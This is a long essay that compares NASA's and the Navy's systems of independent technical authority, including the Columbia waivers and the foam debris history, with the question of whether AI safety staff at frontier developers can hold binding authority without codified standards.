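# Independent Technical Authority in Frontier AI Without Codified Engineering Standards

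## What technical authority is, and the argument about AI

Technical authority is the power to set, approve and maintain the technical requirements that a product must meet, and to grant or refuse exceptions to them. In many firms, the project manager holds this power and also controls the budget and schedule. NASA and the US Navy have separated technical authority from project management for some of their most dangerous machines. Engineers outside the project control the requirements, and a project manager who cannot meet one must ask them for an exception. These engineers hold independent technical authority when the project neither manages nor funds them.

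*Technical Authority*, a paper for the Society of Allied Weight Engineers that draws on a large Navy submarine program, describes an engineering hierarchy kept separate from program management so that money and deadlines do not influence the calculations. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended the same arrangement after the loss of the shuttle. The board reasoned that program managers are by nature sensitive to cost and schedule, so other people should own the requirements and the power to waive them. The journalist Graham Warwick quoted Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

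Companies that train the most capable AI models also employ safety experts who work beside managers with deadlines, so giving those experts technical authority seems natural. One argument against this is that the power would not carry over to AI, because a NASA engineer relies on standards and measured margins when she refuses a manager, and an AI safety researcher has neither.

### One engineer and one pressure limit

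Suppose a firm builds gas tanks for rockets. One engineer owns the pressure requirement, which she has set at 200 bar. Test tanks burst at about 400 bar. Six weeks before delivery, the project manager finds that the rocket needs more gas than planned and that filling the tank to 230 bar would supply it.

If the engineer has technical authority, the manager remains responsible for the rocket but cannot change the fill limit himself. He has to ask her to approve the higher fill, and she may agree, agree for one flight only, or refuse. If she refuses, he can redesign the rocket, accept less gas, or take the dispute to an executive above them both, who must then sign the decision.

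If she were a safety adviser instead, she could write a memo explaining that 230 bar is too high, and the manager could read it and fill the tank anyway without breaking any rule. According to Lawfare, OpenAI previously had a roughly similar structure, in which an internal safety group could recommend measures and the company's leadership chose what to do, subject to a veto by the board.

As a quality inspector she would have more power, but only to enforce a limit that somebody else set. If the limit is 200, she stops a tank that reads 210, but if the manager gets the limit changed to 230, the same tank passes. Burchett (2022), who held technical authority over the small explosive charges that fire ejection seats and similar equipment, makes this distinction in a briefing on the Navy's rules. Certification authority is the power to certify that a product meets an established standard, while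 technical authority is the power to establish the standard. One person may hold both. The Columbia board made a related point about the Navy's reactor program, where the owners of the requirements are also responsible for safety and do not leave it to a separate oversight office.

An auditor checks afterwards whether the firm followed its own procedure for exceptions and kept the records, and reports to the directors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI developers could set up internal audit to provide sustained, evidence-based oversight of catastrophic risks. An auditor's findings could lead a company to change its rules, but the auditor does not decide on the day whether to pressurise the tank to 230 bar.

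A regulator works outside the firm and gets her power from law. She could forbid any company to fill such a tank above 200 bar. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US Congress, would take a step toward this kind of regulation for AI. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the bill would establish licensed verification organizations outside the developers to evaluate whether the companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Technical authority, by contrast, is internal. Its holder needs no statute and can act while the design is still changing, but she is paid by the organization she may have to obstruct.

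### Standards, margins and waivers

A codified standard is a written, agreed criterion or method for checking a design or product. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites a US aviation standard under which the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A written limit works better when people also know the reason for it. According to a NASA article on safety lessons (2013), the lack of a rationale for the launch weather criteria contributed to the faulty decision to fly the Atlas Centaur 67 rocket, which lightning destroyed in 1987.

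A process standard specifies how an organization should work, but not what level of safety its product must reach. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization, is a process standard. The objectives it lists include accountability, transparency, and having enough AI expertise. A firm could satisfy every clause of a process standard for pressure decisions, with minutes and signatures, and still choose 300 bar for the tank.

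Design margin is the known distance between the load or condition expected in use and the point at which a system fails. The tank is filled to 200 bar and bursts at 400, so its margin is 200 bar, and the manager's request would cut that to 170. The engineer knows the burst pressure because the firm has tested real tanks until they burst. She may still be wrong about whether 170 is enough, but she and the manager are arguing about the same quantity.

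A waiver is formal permission to proceed although a requirement is not met. NASA's software engineering handbook separates waivers from "deviations", which release a project from a requirement before it comes under formal change control, but in ordinary speech both are called waivers. According to the same NASA article on safety lessons, a spacecraft for human crews that met every agency standard would probably be too heavy to fly. Some waivers are therefore unavoidable, and granting one is not in itself a sign of bad engineering. The important questions are who grants them and how. NASA has a 53-page standard for requesting relief from its agency-level safety requirements.

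Binding authority is the right to make a decision that others can override only through a named, recorded and higher-level route. If a manager can quietly set a decision aside by not replying to an email, the authority behind it is not binding, whatever its holder's title. NASA's *Governance and Strategic Management Handbook* (2020) provides a fair model. The organization that set a requirement must approve any request to relax it, unless it has formally delegated that job. Managers one level up are told of the request and may overrule the answer. Approved requests go into records that others can retrieve, and an official who overrules a lower-level decision must explain why to the person who raised the issue.

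The burden of proof determines which side must make its case, and therefore what happens when the evidence is unclear. Suppose nobody has tested how the tank ages at 230 bar. With the same evidence, the limit stays at 200 bar if the manager must show that the higher fill is safe, but rises to 230 if the engineer must show that it is dangerous.

Under NASA's handbook, a project must comply with every prescribed requirement unless it obtains formal relief, so whoever wants an exception must argue for it. But an employee who objects to a decision through Formal Dissent, an appeals procedure that can go as high as the agency's Administrator, must give a "clear and sound rationale". An engineer who can point to a written requirement therefore starts from a stronger position than one who merely thinks a decision is wrong, and much of the argument about AI depends on this difference.

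### Frontier AI developers and their own rules

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The models learn patterns from very large amounts of data, and developers discover much of what a model can do only by testing it. These tests, called capability evaluations, might measure how well a model finds and exploits software flaws, or how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers often use the results to judge whether a model has reached a danger threshold.

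The thresholds appear in a frontier safety framework, the developer's own published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards, and who decides. Ziosi and colleagues point out that such thresholds use capability as a proxy for risk, specifying what a model can do but not how likely or severe the harm would be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored these policies on 65 criteria, lists six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had committed to publishing a framework but had not done so.

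### The argument

The case against technical authority for AI safety staff has five steps.

1. In mature fields, the holders of technical authority draw their power from written standards and known design margins.
2. Frontier AI has neither.
3. Without them, a safety judgment rests on contested research, which managers can reasonably dispute.
4. AI safety staff share training, tools and interests with the product teams they judge, so their judgment is not independent either.
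5. AI safety staff therefore cannot hold binding technical authority of the same kind.

This argument is a reconstruction from the work of several writers, most of whom were addressing other questions. None of the works named here makes the whole argument.

The claim about mature fields relies on descriptions of the Navy. The Columbia board reported that the requirements of SUBSAFE, the program that protects US submarines against flooding, were clearly documented and achievable, with few waivers. Burchett's briefing defines technical authority as a power over "technical standards, tools, and processes", so standards are part of the definition. Saying that the engineers' power comes from the documents is a further claim, and the board did not make it. The board put at least as much weight on keeping technical decisions and their funding away from program managers.

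Several writers support the claim that AI lacks standards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) is about assurance cases (also called safety cases), which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Carmakers can base theirs on the ISO 26262 standard, and offshore energy companies can use British regulations from 1992. Frontier AI developers have no equivalent, only voluntary commitments and a growing body of policy work.

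*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* explains why the gap may be hard to close. It lists what engineers do when a device has to work the first time. They know exactly what it should do in every situation they care about and what heat, vibration or attack it must survive. They have models that predict its performance from the tolerances of its parts, with margins for failure, and they run tests that yield enough data to expose what the models leave out. The maker of a sensor can meet these demands, because the sensor must report one quantity every few milliseconds with no more than a stated amount of noise. But nobody could write a specification for an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon, because its value would lie in doing things that nobody had yet thought of.

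The essay is about AGI, a future AI with roughly the abilities of a very capable person, rather than the models on sale today. It is a rebuttal to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had urged AI researchers to adopt the safety practices of other engineering fields and to write the specification, however painful. The essay calls these practices the bare minimum for AI, but adds that nobody yet knows how to apply them.

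Ziosi and colleagues provide the fullest material on how missing standards lead to reasonable dispute. They find a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" in the field. Small changes in prompt wording can shift the result of an evaluation, and a test may miss abilities that appear once users give the model better tools or more computing time. A product manager who receives an unwelcome result can therefore reply, perhaps in good faith, that a different test would have come out differently, while the tank engineer's manager cannot say this about a burst tank.

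Governments have faced the same difficulty. In mid-2026 the US administration was restricting the release of new models on security grounds, but it had no written requirement on which to base a refusal. *What Should Be Done*, an essay in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, complained that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know which safety standards a company would have to meet for a broad release.

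The claim about independence has the least direct support, because most of the relevant writing concerns outsiders. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the supposedly external assessor, defined the scope, and could sometimes block publication of bad results. They add that few organizations have the expertise and computing power to do such work. In the argument about AI, the worry about dependence on the developer extends to employees, who rely on it for their pay as well as for access to the models. The Columbia board's report contains an older parallel. In 1990, government auditors found that the safety offices at NASA's field centers got most of their money from the activities they oversaw.

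### The strong and the weak conclusion

The claim about independence concerns whether a safety expert would refuse in the first place, which is affected by shared training and interests. Standards and margins affect whether she can enforce a refusal. A company could solve either problem without solving the other.

The fifth step also has two readings. On the strong reading, AI safety staff cannot hold binding authority while the science stays as it is. Whatever a company writes in its policy, a refusal without a standard behind it would revert to advice as soon as a manager challenged it. On the weak reading, AI safety staff can hold binding authority, but it must rest on something other than engineering standards and measured margins, perhaps a rule about the burden of proof.

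The two conclusions differ in the words "of the same kind." The first four steps, even if all true, support at most the weak conclusion. The strong one also requires the premise that nothing else could do the job that standards and margins do for the tank engineer. A company that accepts the strong conclusion has little reason to give its safety staff a veto before the standards exist, while one that accepts the weak conclusion could do so now but would have to decide what would support the veto.

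## How NASA warrant holders and naval overseers got their power

In 2003, Space Shuttle managers could waive the requirements that limited them. After the loss of the shuttle Columbia that year, NASA gave that power to engineers outside the program, and it has rearranged the power twice since. The US Navy already separated managing programs from controlling their technical requirements. None of these arrangements relied on written standards alone, so their history helps show what else gave the engineers power.

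### The Shuttle's waivers

The space shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry on February 1, 2003, because foam from its fuel tank had damaged the left wing at launch. All seven crew members died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's organization had as much to do with the accident as the foam. The Shuttle Program was responsible for cost and schedule, but also for safety, technical requirements and waivers, so a manager who wanted a requirement waived could get the waiver from the program he worked for.

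The shuttle program kept a list of 5,396 hazards. In 4,222 cases a failure would have destroyed the orbiter and killed the crew, and 3,233 of those, about three-quarters, had waivers. More than a third of the waivers had gone ten years without review. NASA granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace the part. Many of them may have been unavoidable, but the practice let NASA set aside a requirement whenever a fix was too hard. A committee that examined the process in 1988, after the loss of Challenger, had already found few consistent criteria for approving or rejecting a waiver. It thought the written justifications were biased toward proving the design safe.

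The board's chairman, retired admiral Harold Gehman, told Congress in September 2003 that the program manager had acquired enough authority to trade schedule against safety upgrades (House Committee on Science hearing record, *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report*, 2003). The engineers got their funding from the same program, so Gehman thought they were "not going to tell their boss that he is in trouble." During Columbia's last flight, managers left engineers to prove that the foam strike was dangerous, but without the pictures of the wing that might have shown it.

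### Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE

The Columbia board compared NASA with three organizations that ran dangerous technology with few accidents: the Navy's submarine program SUBSAFE, its Naval Reactors program, and the Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the Air Force. The Navy and the Department of Energy jointly run Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the nuclear propulsion of Navy ships, from research and design to the disposal of old reactors.

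Under both NASA's warrant system and the Navy's SUBSAFE program, program managers control neither the technical requirements that affect safety nor the funding for that work. A SUBSAFE manager who wants to adapt a requirement needs approval from both the organization with final authority over technical requirements and the organization that verifies compliance. SUBSAFE granted few waivers. NASA had also documented its requirements clearly, but it waived them more easily. The difference therefore came more from who could waive the requirements than from how they were documented.

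A central organization with strong technical skills, separate from program management, checks SUBSAFE compliance. NASA nominally had a similar check, a review that certified each Shuttle as ready to fly. But the Shuttle Program controlled both the engineering and the safety work behind the review, so the program was largely checking itself.

Naval Reactors goes further. An independent division of the program sets the limits within which sailors run the reactors day to day. The director of Naval Reactors serves for at least eight years, so a manager who dislikes a ruling cannot expect a more agreeable director soon. The program also keeps a history of the reasoning behind every technical requirement, reasoning that was missing from the weather criteria for Atlas Centaur 67. Contractors send their technical recommendations in formal, peer-reviewed letters. When nobody disagrees with a proposal,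 management must examine it critically itself.

SUBSAFE's quantitative assessments are deterministic rather than probabilistic. Roughly, engineers ask whether a part will withstand a specified load, not how likely it is to fail. This makes requirements easier to enforce, because a part either passes or fails.

By 2003 the nuclear Navy had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. It is hard to tell from this record how much the ownership of requirements contributed, because the Navy programs also had intensive training, more stable budgets and many years of experience with similar machines. The Shuttle had spent about three years in orbit in total. The board inferred from the comparison that separate ownership of requirements was crucial. This is plausible, especially given the Shuttle's waivers, but it rests on a few organizations that differed from NASA in many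 ways.

### What recommendation R7.5-1 asked for

The board considered whether NASA should improve its management practices, ground the Shuttle, or change who controlled the Shuttle's technology. It thought the first option too weak and did not want the second, so it chose the third and asked for a new organization.

Recommendation R7.5-1 called for an independent Technical Engineering Authority, responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or program cost. Its minimum duties were to

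- develop and maintain technical standards for all Shuttle projects;
- be the only body that could waive them;
- analyze trends and risks at every level, from subsystems to the whole enterprise;
- own the systems for analyzing failures and reporting hazards;
- analyze hazards across the whole vehicle;
- decide what counted as an anomalous event;
- verify independently that a Shuttle was ready to launch;
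- approve the plan for recertifying the aging fleet.

Only part of this list concerns standards and waivers. The power to decide what counts as an anomaly applies earlier. If managers class an event as routine maintenance, as they did with foam strikes, it may never reach anyone who could compare it with a requirement. Deciding what counts as an anomaly takes judgment even when good standards exist.

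Separately, the board recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own resources and direct authority over the Shuttle's safety staff. The engineering authority would own the requirements, while the safety office would oversee the program.

Gehman described the new authority to the House Committee on Science as one "management fix" for many of the failures the board had found. People with no interest in cost or schedule would review every waiver and exception. He expected the reviews to matter beyond foam, since the board had found about half a dozen other dangerous problems that NASA had decided to waive. The authority would be independent of the Shuttle program but remain inside NASA. The board specified its functions and left the organization chart to NASA. Another board member, Sheila Widnall of MIT, compared this to giving NASA a set of boundary conditions. Gehman warned that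 the plan would require more government staff, with career paths of their own, and that NASA would need help from Congress to pay for them.

NASA had to prepare a detailed plan for the authority before the Shuttle flew again, but it did not have to build the authority by then. In its final list of recommendations, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board also asked for annual progress reports to Congress.

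### The warrants of 2005

NASA accepted the recommendations. It had begun exchanging safety practices with SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors before the accident, as NASA (2004) noted in its plan for applying the board's findings across the agency. That plan made the safety office responsible for the action on an independent engineering authority, but the rules issued in July 2005 gave the authority to the Chief Engineer.

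NPD 1240.4, a policy directive, defined technical authority and specified who held it, and NPR 1240.1 described the procedure. Under these rules, this authority passed down in steps.

1. The NASA Administrator delegated technical authority over requirements and processes to the Chief Engineer.
2. The Chief Engineer delegated parts of it to named experts by issuing warrants. A warrant belonged to a person and not to a post, and the rules called for proven experts with mature judgment.
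3. Some warrants covered a system. The Shuttle had separate warrant holders for the orbiter, propulsion and ground operations, and the International Space Station had another.
4. Other warrants covered an engineering discipline across all of NASA. Their holders set the standards for the discipline, and system warrant holders drew on their advice.
5. Each warrant holder built a network of "trusted agents" around the agency, who gathered and analyzed data. The warrant holder remained accountable for the result.

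Suppose the manager from the gas-tank example had worked on the Shuttle in late 2005 and wanted to fill a propulsion tank to 230 bar instead of 200. He would have asked the propulsion warrant holder. She would have consulted the warrant holder for the relevant discipline, perhaps structures, and looked at the hazard analysis. She could then have approved a formal variance, or refused and suggested another design. Warrant holders also had to state their position on the requirements at reviews such as the one before a flight.

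The rules set three conditions for independence. A person with delegated authority had to be funded from outside the program, could not report to a program or project manager, and had to hold the authority separately from the program's management structure. The conditions block different kinds of pressure. An engineer on a separate budget might still worry about her promotion if the project manager were her boss. If she had a different boss, the manager might still be able to overrule her under the project's own procedures.

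To meet the funding condition, NASA set up a pool of money at headquarters, and warrant holders and their helpers charged their warrant work to it. The Chief Engineer set the budget and a senior management council approved the funds. A project manager could not cut off funding for an engineer who had refused him. But the mission directorates, the headquarters divisions that ran NASA's programs, were responsible for providing the pool's resources. The engineers' funding was therefore less separate from the directorates than from project managers, although the board had asked for direct funding from headquarters.

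A further limit was that a warrant holder's authority equaled a program manager's only on matters of human safety. On everything else, the manager could still balance cost, schedule and technical risk as he thought best. For example, the warrant holder had equal authority over the tank if it could injure an astronaut or a technician, but not if its failure would only have ruined an experiment.

The warrant holder did not have final authority, even on human safety. Either she or the manager could take a disagreement about safe and reliable operations to senior management at NASA headquarters, which would settle it, and the manager could not proceed until it did. The safety offices kept their own role and independently checked compliance after the engineers had checked it.

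### Griffin's three certifications

The warrants did not last long. In 2006 NASA's Administrator, Michael Griffin, and its Chief Engineer moved technical authority into the agency's existing engineering departments, and NASA abolished both the system and the discipline warrants. Authority now ran through the directors of NASA's field centers to their engineering directorates and to each project's chief engineer. The organization responsible for a discipline, rather than one expert, now owned its requirements.

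The warrant holders had formed what NASA called a virtual organization, spread across departments that had their own managers. Under the new system, an engineer who refused a waiver had the support of a whole department, but the same departments also supplied engineers to do the projects' technical work.

Griffin explained his reasoning in an email to NASA executives on April 19, 2006. He wrote that a program manager works within limits that other people set. The law fixes his funding, and outside commitments such as treaties and contracts may fix his schedule. Likewise, an authority outside the program sets the technical requirements for safe operation. The manager may cut the mission's content or spend his money differently, but he may not change those requirements.

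Before a flight, three parties therefore had to certify three different things. The table applies them to the tank.

| Who certifies | What they certify | In the tank example | What the answer rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical authority | The requirements will support safe operations | 200 bar is a safe limit | Burst tests, analysis and engineering judgment |
| Program manager | The requirements have been met | The tank holds no more than 200 bar | The written limit and a gauge reading |
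| Safety office | The manager has complied | The reading is genuine and the records agree | The written limit and the project's records |

Written requirements matter most in the second and third rows. Without a written limit, the manager would have nothing to certify and the safety office would have nothing to check. But for the first certification, the engineer has to decide whether 200 bar is the right limit, and she cannot justify that limit by citing it. She may use other standards, such as a required ratio between bursting pressure and working pressure, but somebody had to judge those adequate as well.

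Because the limit is written down, she can decide once, with the test results in front of her, and technicians and inspectors can apply her decision for years in her absence. The limit also leaves the burden of proof with the manager, who has to make his case to her before he can exceed 200 bar. Without it, she would have to notice his plan in time to object.

Griffin sent a second email on May 8 to correct some engineers who had concluded that they now owned every requirement. Requirements about what a mission should achieve belonged to the program side. Engineers could argue that a manager was making a poor technical tradeoff, and the manager should listen, but the decision was his unless the Administrator's office overruled him, which Griffin said would be "a big deal."

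### When a refusal is binding

NASA made the new arrangement permanent in *NPR 7120.5D*, its rules for managing space flight programs, which took effect in March 2007. The agency now had three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and health. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, whether their decisions were binding depended on who had set the requirement.

If a technical authority had set a requirement, the ruling on a request to waive it was binding. The project could accept the ruling, appeal to a higher level or withdraw its request. But projects also wrote their own requirements, which NASA calls derived requirements, as a design developed. A project board could change these itself if the change did not breach a higher-level requirement. The technical authority sat on the board and could formally dissent, but the manager could proceed at his own risk while others considered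 the dissent, as long as the next level of management knew.

The FAQs illustrate this with a pressure vessel, whose safety factor here is the pressure that bursts it divided by the pressure in use. The agency requires a factor of *N*, and a cautious project adds an extra *m*. The project may later drop the *m* on its own, but it needs the technical authority's approval to go below *N*.

The same rule would change the outcome for the tank in the earlier example, which bursts at 400 bar. Its safety factor is 2 at 200 bar and about 1.74 at 230 bar. If the agency requires a factor of 2, the manager needs a waiver for 230 bar, and the engineer's refusal is binding. If the agency requires only 1.5 and the project chose 2 for itself, the project board can approve 230 bar, and the engineer can only dissent. She can stop the manager only in the first case, although her expertise, test results and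 source of salary are the same in both.

An engineer with technical authority over a project got such requirements from NASA headquarters or her field center rather than writing them herself. She could not issue a binding direction based only on her own opinion. She had to consult the leading engineers in the discipline and give the project a view that represented at least her center's engineering organization. The warrant system had relied more on the individual, although warrant holders also consulted widely.

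NASA did keep one power that was not tied to a particular requirement. A September 2007 training presentation, also called *Technical Authority*, quotes a directive that let the chief of safety suspend any operation or project activity in an extreme case where the risk to people, property or the success of the mission was unacceptable. The directive did not say that anyone had to have broken a written rule, so the chief could stop work on his own assessment of the risk. However, the word "extreme" limits this power to emergencies and makes it a poor tool for ordinary design disputes.

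### NASA's arrangement in 2026

The structure from 2006 and 2007 is still largely in place. According to NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer*, technical authority passes from the Administrator through the associate administrator, the agency's third-ranking official, to the chiefs of engineering, safety and health. The chiefs pass it to the directors of the field centers, who delegate it to selected individuals. The technical authorities approve changes and waivers to their own requirements, but the program manager remains responsible for the safe conduct of the program.

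The top of this structure changed in May 2026. The organization rules in NASA (2023) had put the associate administrator in charge of the mission directorates, the field centers, and the engineering and safety offices, so the two chains of command met in one official below the Administrator. NASA (2026) announced that the mission directorates would report directly to the Administrator, Jared Isaacman. The center directors still report to the associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, who has also become chief engineer.

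This separates the two sides more clearly in one respect, because the official who heads the engineering line no longer supervises the mission directorates. The chains now meet only at the top, as Griffin had wanted. But the same man is now both chief engineer and associate administrator, so a center engineer can no longer appeal from one to the other. A dispute that he cannot settle would presumably go to the Administrator's office, which is directly in charge of the programs and has given speed as one of the reasons for the reorganization. NASA said that the double role would ensure "continuity and autonomy in critical engineering decisions." Whether it does will depend on how he handles requests from programs under schedule pressure.

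NASA's list of its leaders shows a separate chief of safety, Nathan Vassberg, so the double role did not include that office. *NASA Names Astronaut Christina Koch Acting Deputy Chief Engineer* (Dodson, 2026) reports that Koch, an engineer and astronaut who flew on the Artemis II mission this year, was to be the chief engineer's new acting deputy from November 1.

### Five sources of power

The engineers in these organizations drew their power from standards, money, reporting lines, stature and expertise. At NASA, engineers or safety staff sometimes had one of these and still could not stop a program.

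Written requirements give power to whoever controls the waivers. Standards gave an engineer an advantage because projects had to come to her for exceptions. The Shuttle program had documented requirements in 2003, but they restrained it very little because it could waive them itself.

Money and reporting lines protected the engineer after she had refused. Under the 2007 system, NASA explained, a project's technical authority was funded separately from the project, and engineering managers signed her performance appraisal. Engineers paid by the project could not hold the authority. On certain projects, though, the technical authority could also manage systems engineering, and the project manager then had a say in the appointment. As a safeguard, according to the training presentation *Technical Authority*, that person could not be given the power to waive agency or center requirements, and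 could not decide alone whether to waive the project's own.

Managers are more likely to take a refusal seriously when it comes from someone with stature, which the Naval Reactors director has partly because of his long term in office. After the Challenger accident, NASA created a safety office at headquarters under an associate administrator, but his rank was not enough. The Columbia board found that he made policy and gave advice but had no direct authority over safety work in the field.

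Expertise makes a technical judgment worth deferring to. In Shuttle-era meetings, the program's side often had more information and better means of analysis than the safety staff, who struggled to win the argument. But expertise alone did not give engineers the power to make binding decisions. When NASA abolished the warrants, it planned a corps of Technical Fellows, who would be among its best engineers, to lead the engineering disciplines at pay comparable to that of senior executives. The plan stated that they would not exercise technical authority.

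An organization's chief executive could grant separate funding, a new reporting line and a senior rank in a single order. Expertise takes longer to build, and a number such as the safety factor for a pressure vessel must be based on tests and operating experience.

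## Whether authority depends on written standards

Written standards may help engineers exercise technical authority, but they are neither sufficient nor necessary for it. The Shuttle program had clear requirements that its engineers could not enforce, and the Navy controlled its first nuclear submarines while much of the rulebook was still unwritten. Both cases count against the premise, used in the argument about AI, that engineers who hold technical authority draw their power from written standards and known margins.

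### A requirement that no flight met

The Shuttle's external fuel tank held liquid oxygen and hydrogen at hundreds of degrees below zero, and a coat of foam kept ice from forming on the outside. Anything that fell off the tank could hit the orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew. Parts of the orbiter's heat shield were so delicate that a thumbnail could mark them.

The designers therefore wrote two requirements. The first read, "No debris shall emanate from the critical zone of the External Tank," with an exception for normal wear from heating. The second required the heat shield to withstand only impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a paper clip dropped from waist height. The second requirement depended on the first, since a fragile heat shield was acceptable only if nothing hit it.

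According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA failed to meet the debris requirements on every mission. After the first flight, in 1981, it had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said afterwards that they would have had trouble clearing Columbia to fly if they had known how much debris to expect. Over the life of the program, orbiters returned with an average of 143 gouges in their tiles.

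NASA also had a rule that once the program classed such an event as an "In-Flight Anomaly", a specific part of the agency had to resolve it before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the crew or the vehicle. In principle, this put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to fly. But the program decided what counted as an anomaly and what resolved one. The table shows how it used that discretion. The "bipod ramp" was a wedge of foam, shaped by hand, near the point where the tank joined the orbiter.

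| Flight | What happened | What the program did |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | A 19-by-12-inch piece of the bipod ramp came off | Repaired the tiles and closed the anomaly, with no mention of correcting the foam loss |
| January 1992 | The orbiter took 159 hits | Launched the next mission before closing the anomaly, for the first time |
| June 1992 | A 26-by-10-inch piece came off and caused the largest area of tile damage in Shuttle history | One office called the damage an "accepted flight risk", while another said it was not a safety issue |
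| April 1993 | Debris damaged a large area of tile | Called the debris "in-family", meaning within past experience |
| November 1997 | The orbiter took 308 hits | Tried fixes over nine missions, then closed the anomaly because shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level" |
| October 2002 | A 240-cubic-inch corner of the bipod ramp came off and hit a booster | Declined to class the loss as an anomaly |

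The board described how a serious worry slowly became a matter of maintenance between flights. In her chapter of *NASA Cultures*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who worked on the board's staff, puts the start of this change earlier. NASA expected launch and flight to damage some tiles and budgeted for replacing them at the design stage, so it already had a category for the damage when the first orbiter came back. She found no series of worried memos about foam like the one about the seals that failed on Challenger. If Vaughan is right, NASA was planning for tile damage as routine upkeep before the first launch, even though its own specification ruled out the debris that caused much of it.

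The last case in the table came two flights before Columbia's. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the foam loss as an anomaly. The program's control board instead asked the tank project to find the cause by December 5, although the next Shuttle was due to launch on November 10. The deadline later slipped until after Columbia's planned return.

At the readiness review on October 31, the tank project argued that foam had never caused dangerous damage and, incorrectly, that the ramp's design had not changed. The headquarters safety office presented an estimate that the ramp had a 99 percent chance of keeping its foam. Investigators later found that the left ramp had shed foam on seven of the 72 flights with usable pictures, about one in ten. NASA's head of safety questioned the tank project's reasoning, and those at the meeting agreed to call foam an "accepted risk" instead of "not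 a safety-of-flight issue". The Shuttle then flew with the same tank design.

### The request for pictures

Columbia launched on January 16, 2003. The next day, photo analysts saw that a large piece of debris had struck the left wing. NASA and its contractors formed the Debris Assessment Team to estimate the damage.

The team used a model called Crater, which calculates how deep a projectile will penetrate a tile from the projectile's size, density and speed and the tile's strength and density. Engineers had checked Crater against projectiles of up to three cubic inches, but the foam measured about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as large. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile itself. The engineers discounted this prediction because the model had overestimated damage in the small tests and did not account for the tile's denser lower layer.

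For the carbon panels on the wing's leading edge, they used a similar model based on ice tests, which predicted penetration at any angle above 15 degrees. One of their scenarios had the foam hitting a panel at 21 degrees. They judged that foam, being lighter than ice, would not get through. Some of them were uncomfortable with this, but nobody analyzed the panels further.

Pictures of the wing would have reduced the guesswork, and the military could have tried to take them while Columbia was in orbit. NASA engineers and managers made three separate requests for them. The team's request came from its co-chair, Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat shield, who emailed his managers on January 21 to ask whether NASA could "petition (beg)" an outside agency for help. Because he went through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, program managers thought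 engineers wanted the pictures but the flight didn't need them.

Two other managers had meanwhile approached the Defense Department. On January 22 Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked several colleagues whether they had a "requirement" for pictures. They said no, but she did not ask the team analyzing the strike. NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it.

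The Debris Assessment Team then discussed whether it could show a "mandatory need" for the pictures. When investigators later asked what the phrase meant, most members shrugged. They thought the need was obvious, but could not cite a rule that made it mandatory. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", printed it and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it. He later said he had not wanted to bypass the chain of command. NASA's head of safety had also heard about a possible request and left the matter to Shuttle management.

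This episode could support the view that authority depends on written standards. Managers asked for a requirement, the engineers had none, and they did not get the photographs they wanted. A written rule that NASA must photograph any orbiter after an unusual strike would have given Rocha something to cite and might have changed the outcome.

The engineers already had rules in their favor. The debris specification prohibited the event they were analyzing. Under standing procedures, a group like theirs, working on an event outside past experience, should also have become a "Tiger Team" with defined duties and a place in the mission's organization, but the program never gave them that status. Another rule would have helped only if someone outside the program could require the program to follow it.

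The premise treats margins, as well as standards, as a source of authority. The engineers did lack a known margin here, because nobody had tested how hard a blow the wing panels could take from a large piece of foam. The investigators ran such tests after the accident. In the board's view, safety experts in an agency with a strong safety culture would have had the authority to run them beforehand. In this case, authority could therefore have produced the missing margin.

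### Fewer inspections under ISO 9000

The debris requirement described the product, but in the same years NASA was also adopting a process standard, the ISO 9000 series for quality management, which manufacturers use to keep their work consistent. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that the human space flight program cut mandatory inspection points by more than half as it aligned its inspections with ISO 9000 and 9001.

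The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that Kennedy Space Center, which prepared Shuttles for launch, had reduced its government inspections by more than 80 percent. Marshall Space Flight Center cut its government inspection points from 49,000 in 1990 to 13,700 in 2002.

The board thought the standard suited repetitive work such as running an airline, where a technician may do the same job dozens of times a week, whereas a Shuttle technician might do a given job three or four times a year. Managers at Kennedy also discouraged inspectors from formally rejecting a contractor's work. Although the inspectors had a written standard and the formal power to reject work, they recorded only 20 rejections in the 141,127 inspections between October 2000 and March 2003 in which they could have rejected something. Technicians and inspectors told the board that they doubted this rate.

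The standard was probably not the main reason NASA cut the inspections. NASA had moved much of the Shuttle work to a single contractor in the 1990s and was short of staff, so it might have cut them anyway. The board also considered these problems unrelated to the loss of Columbia. The episode is still a fair warning about process standards, because NASA could adopt one while checking far less of the hardware.

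### Rules for a new kind of reactor

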